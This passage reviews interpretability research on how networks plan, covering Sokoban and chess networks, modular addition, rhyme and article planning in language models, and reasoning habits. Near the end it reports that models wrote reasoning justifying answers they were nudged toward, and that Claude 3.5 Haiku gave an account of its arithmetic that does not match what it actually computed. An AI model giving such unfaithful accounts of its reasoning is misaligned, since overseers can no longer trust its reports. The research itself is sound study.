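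Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the network take a different step from the one it was about to take. This worked 86 per cent of the time with the box channels and 53 per cent with the player channels, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Edits based on probes worked 83 and 21 per cent of the time, respectively. The researchers attribute the gap to the probes relying partly on channels that vary with the plan but don't affect behaviour.

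A separate test supported the role of negative values in pruning plans. On one large board, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network abandoned it for another turning. When the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive, the plan ran straight through the wall. Across a wider sample of such cases, the same change stopped the pruning 85 per cent of the time in channels for distant moves, but only 49 per cent of the time in channels for the next ten moves or so, where negative values also come from the competition between directions.

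Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension filters in four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. Most of the networks also showed the competition between directions. So this design and training regularly produce the procedure, and a finding about one such network probably applies to others.

Knowing the mechanism also helped to explain why networks trained on 10 by 10 boards often fail on much larger ones. Values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, so a long plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain these values by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 by 40 level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.) The researchers also had to replace the network's last stage, which only accepts 10 by 10 boards, with a small classifier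 that reads the next step. Once strengthened, the parts that extend paths therefore work far beyond the board sizes used in training, though still only for pushing boxes.

Networks with different layouts can build the same sort of plan at different speeds. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to other recurrent Sokoban networks, which carry activity over from one step to the next. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at the start than a two-layer one, but the smaller network caught up over the next few steps. The two solved almost equally many puzzles, so their scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

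### Looking ahead in chess

Chess engines usually combine a neural network, which suggests promising moves, with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program from Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, and studied the network alone, which still played very strongly. To find positions that call for looking ahead, they kept about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

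The network is a transformer that stores a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a chess puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move, then copied the vector for one square from the altered run into the original. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's vector in a middle layer lowered the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent drop was from 50 to about 37 per cent.

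Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, and one head often carried information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first. Cutting this single link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, would lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing the correct move to 18 per cent or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as a knight, and seem to compute what the piece could do after its second move. A probe could also identify the landing square of the second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

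Both networks store information about a future move on the squares it involves, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Sokoban network | Chess network |
|---|---|---|
| Where a future move appears | the square that the box or player leaves | the square where the piece lands |
| How information travels | between neighbouring squares, in repeated updates | between distant squares, in one pass through 15 layers |
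| How far ahead | up to about 50 steps | clearly to the player's second move, faintly to the fourth |
| How a bad line loses | negative values spread back along the path | not known |

Some of these differences come from the network designs the researchers started with. Apart from a summary of the whole board, the Sokoban network can only pass information to nearby squares, so it has to build a path bit by bit.

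Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, and did not describe the full procedure. Cruz found that it does consider alternatives, since damaging the squares for one good line often made it choose another. The heads involved also depended on the position. The head that carries information back from the second move mattered most when the opponent recaptures on the square where the first piece landed and the player then moves elsewhere. Two other heads mattered most when all three moves land on the same square, and in some positions no single head stood out. The first head also helped with later moves, so the network reuses some of its parts when looking different distances ahead. Looking ahead in chess therefore involves more than one mechanism inside a single network.

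More recent work on Leela ties its calculations closely to chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of a newer version into thousands of simpler features. Many correspond to chess concepts, such as the squares a bishop can reach or a threat of checkmate. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate only a 29 per cent chance and preferred a pawn capture. The researchers traced this choice to features that overrated the need for defence.

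Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such mistakes are common. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some middle layer of the network ranked the correct move first, but the final layers replaced it, often with a quieter move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found were still present. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its tendency to play safe, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. A system can therefore have a working planning mechanism and still fail a test of planning, if something else overrides the result.

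### Two ways to add

Networks plan differently in Sokoban and chess, which is unsurprising because the tasks differ. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a clearer case of one function with two mechanisms. They trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Clocks use the same arithmetic with 12, so three hours after 10 is 1.

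Both procedures turn each number into a point on a circle. On a clock face, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The procedure that Zhong and colleagues call Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The Pizza procedure takes the point midway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim, on the line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, is further out on the same line. Every total has its own line, so the network only has to detect which line the midpoint is on.

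If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two procedures score a possible answer c to the sum a + b as follows:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 whatever the numbers are. Pizza gives it 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0.71 for 11 and 2. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer scores 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

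When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to its three main circles, it got 91.4 per cent of sums right, and with only one circle it got 32.8 per cent. A Clock network still got every sum right with three. The main difference between the two networks was that the Clock network had learned attention, while the Pizza network had fixed attention, which makes it harder to multiply the two inputs as the Clock method requires.

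Other researchers now dispute whether the procedures really differ. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe Clock and Pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm. In it, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the only candidate in every set. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the pattern expected of Pizza in the first layer of both. They concluded that Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

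*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still finds networks that look like Clock on Zhong and colleagues' measure, which tracks whether scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. These networks measured 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the original Clock network and 0.17 for Pizza. But the paper also shows that the two procedures are easy to confuse, since formulas for one explained 81 per cent of the variation in artificial data from the other.

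This dispute is partly about facts and partly about how finely to describe a mechanism, as in the argument over corkscrews. The abstract description is enough to predict that both kinds of network will add correctly, but we need the detailed one to predict which sums go wrong when somebody removes a circle.

### Parts that serve one game

The filters that extend a path in Sokoban contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently capable agents must encode such information somewhere in their policy, and in the Sokoban network researchers can identify the weights that do this. But these weights describe how boxes move on a grid, so they have no obvious use in chess, let alone in planning a laboratory experiment.

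Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network of the same design that plays Mini PacMan, a simple maze game, and in a Sokoban network of a different design. Training can therefore produce planning mechanisms in more than one network. But each network was trained separately, so these results don't show whether one mechanism can work for two games.

Evidence of reuse would look more like a result about arithmetic in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found the model uses the same addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. A similar test for planning would take one network that plays both Sokoban and another game, disable the channels that hold its Sokoban plans, and check whether it plans worse in the other game. None of these studies tried this.

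## Planning mechanisms found inside language models

The same language model can write poems, computer code and answers to questions, so researchers can check whether the same parts of the network do the planning in more than one task. They have studied rhyming couplets most. A model trained to predict the next token could write the second line one token at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet.

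### Rabbit and habit

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it produced this line, they trained another network, called a transcoder, to reproduce part of Haiku's computation with many simple units. Most of these units, called features, respond to one recognisable idea. At the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of its reply, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

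When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The two lines diverge after the third word, so the planned rhyme had influenced the words before it as well as the last word. The researchers could also inject a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green". Across 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, changing the features worked only at the line break.

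This is planning by the strict definition, since Haiku wrote "like a" partly because the phrase led towards a word still to come. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or Haiku may not always plan.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. It wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a later word, and if suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature they found for Gemma's line met these criteria. One group of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that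 favoured "habit" affected the output only when Gemma reached the last word, which Nainani and colleagues call improvisation.

Both models rhymed, and a reader of the two couplets would have no reason to describe the models differently. We would still expect them to differ when few words rhyme with the first line. A model that plans can write towards one of those words, while one that improvises may reach the end of its line with none of them fitting.

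Gemma does plan in some other tasks. Nainani and colleagues gave it simple programming problems, including one to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which the code calls item 1 because it counts from 0. As Gemma wrote the comma after the list's name, a feature that promoted the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Gemma closed the bracket at once, left out the instruction about what to sort by, and failed the test. In other problems Gemma improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Whether Gemma-2-2B plans therefore depends on the task, and sometimes on the word.

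On problems that the instruction-trained version of Gemma solved, the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, did well where the solution was improvised and worse where it involved planning. The base version still showed signs of planning, so instruction training seems to have improved an existing ability.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) study how this ability changes with model size. They distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, something inside the model represents a word or idea and causes the model to write it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that suit the planned one. Haiku did both when it wrote about the rabbit.

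A model can represent a word it will write later without that representation shaping the words in between. Given "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation doesn't affect the next word, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. Hanna and Ameisen also reject the idea that a model plans whenever a probe can read its future words, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable future words but needs no plan.

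One study tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on sentences where a small word depends on a later one.

| The model reads | It should write next | Because it will then write |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

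The experiments on "a" and "an" were the most detailed. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was right, which is easy because "a" is much more common. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they knew the answer. On the dog problems, some could work out that one dog was left and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

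The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote "a" or "an", and these activated other features that favour "an". Where a model had succeeded, Hanna and Ameisen set its planning features to zero, and it did worse on the "an" sentences. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the same features by five, and it did much better on those sentences. Multiplying random features didn't help. Changing the planning features made little difference to sentences that needed "a", which a model can get right by defaulting to "a".

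The boost also worked in the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, so they already had part of the mechanism. When these models failed, far fewer of their planning features were active than when they succeeded.

When the researchers boosted the planning features and held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it passed through the features for choosing an article. This is evidence against the explanation that, without any planning, the feature for "accountant" pushes the model directly towards "an" because the two words so often occur together. Another explanation without planning is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but that is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where similar features appeared.

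Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" is about the shortest plan possible. To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Its circuit, the set of connected features behind the output, was mostly active towards the end of the second line. There, features that track the approaching end of a line made the model look back to the end of the first line, retrieve its sound and choose a word to match.

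Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The 8-billion and 14-billion models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which is forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but the new words did not lead to the new rhyme any better than the old ones. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the old line and from the new one, kept boosting the new rhyme's features, and asked the model to finish each line, it produced the new rhyme about equally often for both.

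In a small minority of couplets, the larger models planned a short phrase. For instance, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting features like this during ordinary stories sometimes led the models to write a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", and this happened more often in larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and do not use one circuit for every planning task. A model with limited capacity first learns to plan where planning comes up often and improves its predictions most. The successful circuits do share a pattern, in which features for the planned word activate other features that prepare for it.

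### Where models keep the rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a broader conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning a "universal mechanism". To *steer* a model towards a rhyme, they averaged its activity over many lines ending in that rhyme, subtracted its average over lines ending in another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single position near the end of a new first line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the intended rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without it.

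This conflicts with the finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises, and much of the conflict comes from where the steering happens. Every model responded to steering on the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. Replacing the activity for "wing" there with the activity for words ending in "-ight" is much like replacing the word itself, so even a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would look back and rhyme with the new sound.

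Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning by removing the last word of the second line and having the model complete that line without seeing the first line. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. But a model that improvises could also pass this test. Suppose ten words fit the end of the second line equally well and only one rhymes with the first line. The improviser picks that word. Shown the second line alone, it will pick the same word again one time in ten, which may be well above the rate for an unrelated rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test, which compares the new line with the old one, is harder to pass without planning. It could still miss some planning, since their method found only a moderate share of the features that carry rhymes and they tested only Qwen models.

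*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents from what it uses. In the larger Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. In ordinary text, probes reading eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models were processing couplets differently.

They then copied activity from one run into another, as Jenner and colleagues had done with chess positions. The two runs used couplets that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the model switched to the second couplet's rhyme when they replaced the activity in all layers at one position.

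| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break to rhyme. The other models kept relying on the first line's last word, although in the larger ones the rhyme could also be decoded at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads about halfway through the layers carry information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing the output of these five heads reproduced about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

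Each figure in the table comes from only five pairs of couplets with 20 attempts each, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to chance. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The models rhyme at broadly similar rates but store the rhyme in different places. Haiku had chosen a particular word at the line break, but another model that stores a sound there may not have.

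Position also matters in Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026). The first version reported that Haiku's "planning site" also exists in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin gave Gemma four-line poems that lacked only the last word, suppressed the natural rhyme and injected the word "around" at each position in turn. At the best position, which was the last one before the missing word, the probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46 per cent. In a correction of July 2026, Jacopin reported that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models, and renamed the place a "commitment site". No words come between this site and the rhyme, so the model isn't planning there by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

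Jacopin also reported that steering with average differences, the method that worked for Maar and colleagues, changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The steering position could explain this too, since Jacopin steered just before the missing word, while Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line.

### The same pattern in different parts

These studies differ on how widely models plan, but they find that different tasks use different parts of the model. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line. In four couplets, giving these heads the activity they would have under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. When models were answering questions, the researchers also steered them from one answer towards another, such as from "an eye" to "a heart", and the models wrote "a"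 more often before the noun. The two rhyme heads contributed little to this change, and a different head seemed most important.

Jacopin compared rhyming with recalling facts in Llama 3.2 1B. In both tasks the model settled on an answer in its early layers, attention heads carried it forward, and no later layer corrected it. Five heads recurred across the rhyming prompts, and none was among the ten most important for facts. Each of the four rhyming prompts had a different leading head, so rhyming itself may involve several circuits, though four prompts are too few to settle that.

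Finding the same pattern in two tasks supports weaker predictions than finding the same component in both. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so any transformer that uses the first line's rhyme in the second line must have attention heads that carry it there. Likewise, a robot that gets its directions at the entrance must remember them to turn correctly at a fork. Researchers can use the pattern to decide what to look for in the next task, but it doesn't give them a reason to expect that practice at rhyming would make a model better at choosing articles such as "a" or "an".

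Models also look further ahead in some tasks than in others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed a model's activity into short codes and measured how much the codes from before an answer revealed about its later parts. On tasks that required looking ahead, the activity held information about tokens well beyond the next one. Where only local grammar mattered, the information was mostly about the next token. The models' activity also held information about correct answers that they didn't give. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use their measure only to compare settings, not as a direct measure of planning, and it doesn't show that the models use the information.

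### Named steps in written reasoning

Reasoning models do much of their planning in readable text. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues labelled four habits in such text: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (reasoning from the goal to what it requires). Verification resembles obstacle detection, and backtracking resembles replanning.

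Gandhi and colleagues studied two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 65 from 3, 6, 7 and 50, a player working backwards can subtract 50 from 65, set the remaining 15 as a subgoal, and make it with 3 × 7 − 6. Both models received the same reinforcement learning training, but Qwen improved a great deal while Llama soon stopped improving. Before training, Qwen already showed four habits that Llama mostly lacked, which were checking its work, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards.

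The researchers then trained Llama on worked examples full of these habits before the reward training, and it matched Qwen or did better. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well, provided they showed the habits, so the habits themselves helped Llama learn and it wasn't just copying correct solutions. Llama also caught up after extra training on mathematical web text selected for the same habits.

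That last result is some evidence of transfer, since reading about mathematics helped with a number game. But the two are closely related, and the experiments don't show that a model with these habits in Countdown would use them well in a laboratory. The labels also describe only text. As with McDermott's wishful mnemonics, a name is weak evidence about the process behind it.

Also in 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues studied smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, using 500 tasks of ten kinds. They found directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to habits such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. Steering a model along one of these directions made the habit more frequent, and steering it the opposite way made the habit rarer. The tasks were more varied than Countdown, so the result suggests that such controls aren't tied to one type of problem.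 But it concerns how often a model backtracks, and a model that backtracks more often doesn't necessarily do so at the right moments. A stricter test of a shared mechanism would find the direction using only mathematics problems, use it to steer the model on a different task such as planning a journey, and measure whether the model's plans improved.

Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer chose it first and then wrote reasoning to justify it. Anthropic's researchers found a simpler mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model worked out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately, then combined them. When asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

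### Many shallow circuits or a few shared parts

Some AI safety writers infer from findings like these that a language model contains an enormous number of small, shallow circuits. In one pass, a model's computation can be only about as deep as its number of layers, roughly a hundred. On this view, each circuit handles a narrow pattern and can use what the others produce, and training strengthens the useful ones. The result is something between the delivery robot's lookup table and its simple rule of moving closer, on a huge scale. This would explain how a model can be very capable without any part that searches for ways to reach a goal. Supporters also say that when models get stuck, they tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to work out a new one.

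If language models plan with many separate mechanisms, developers could in principle find and weaken harmful circuits one at a time, and wouldn't face a general planner that could apply any of its abilities to a new goal.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* similarly predicts that a task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, should matter more for a model's success than for a person's. The Qwen-3 results partly fit. The smaller models did well with the common "a" and badly with the rarer "an", and Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan sooner in common tasks. The results also count against Yudkowsky's expectation that training finds one set of overlapping patterns for many problems before it finds separate solutions, because these models learned to plan for an article without learning to plan a line of verse.

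The depth limit applies only to a single pass, and a reasoning model makes thousands of passes before it answers. Each pass can build on the tokens written so far and on internal activity from earlier positions, so a long calculation doesn't have to fit into a hundred layers. Many simple steps can also add up to something different in kind. People make plans that take years, even though each of their thoughts is limited too.

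The researchers' tools may make a circuit look shallower than it is. In a small artificial network whose true workings were known, researchers found that transcoders of the kind Anthropic used can reproduce the outputs of a calculation with several steps while wrongly describing it as a sum of one-step calculations. If this happens in large models too, some of the evidence for shallow circuits is partly a product of the method.

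There is also direct evidence that some circuits serve many purposes. In Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in sums, tables of astronomical measurements and academic references. In one reference, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. Haiku also used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A smaller model shared fewer features between languages, so reuse may increase with model size.

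*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has the strongest evidence for reuse, and its evidence comes from newer models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers averaged over a thousand texts to find a direction in the model's activity that tends to make it say that word, immediately or later. They could then read the model's activity as a short list of words and swap one word for another. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

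One experiment used another couplet, which began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the word "fight" appeared in the model's activity, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in that activity, the model wrote "Prepared to face the morning light". So a model more recent than Haiku also prepares for its rhyme in at least some couplets.

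Another experiment tested whether different processes use the same representation. The researchers gave the model several prompts about France and replaced "France" with "China" in its internal activity the same way each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. They repeated this for 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may handle elsewhere.

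A related experiment is closer to replanning. The model read a record of its past choices between A and B, ending with A, and learned that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in its internal activity before it answered. When the researchers swapped these words, the model changed its choice in both the happy and sad cases. So one internal summary of whether to repeat or switch controlled the action. But the prompt named both strategies, and the model had only a single choice to make, not a longer plan to revise.

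Not all processing goes through these representations. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer to a question about a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the list of words, but a number did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens this to the difference between keeping your balance, which people do without noticing, and deciding where to go shopping.

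So a single model can use the same information by two routes. One is routine and specialised, and the other puts the information in a form that many processes can use. This fits neither entirely separate circuits nor one general planner. Removing the most active of these words from the model's activity left its writing fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning. We would expect such broad harm from damage to a shared component, but it doesn't show that the component plans. Separate circuits for planning a poem and planning an experiment could both depend on this common format, and training one would not have to improve the other.

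A common format would still support some predictions. If a model represents its goal in this format, changing the goal should affect its behaviour in many tasks, as replacing France with China affected many answers. But how well the model pursues the goal in each task would depend on circuits that may be separate.

Nearly all the studies of open models used systems far weaker than today's best. Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with complex planning. They also report that few open studies of circuits go above 8 billion parameters, and that the necessary transcoders mostly don't exist for larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro can often solve planning problems with hundreds of steps, but none of these studies traced how a model does this. The Claude models are stronger, but outsiders cannot examine their internal activity, and most of the detailed results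 come from short texts.

Whether models plan with one mechanism or many may depend on their size and training. The planning that Hanna and Ameisen measured increased with model size, and backward planning developed more slowly than forward planning. They also suggest why training could matter. In ordinary training on text, the model always sees the correct next word, so if it predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from "an". A model trained by reward on its own output has to continue from its mistake, which could put more pressure on it to plan. Developers now give their strongest models a great deal of this reward training, often on long tasks, so planning circuits in those models could be more common and more widely shared than the ones in Qwen-3.
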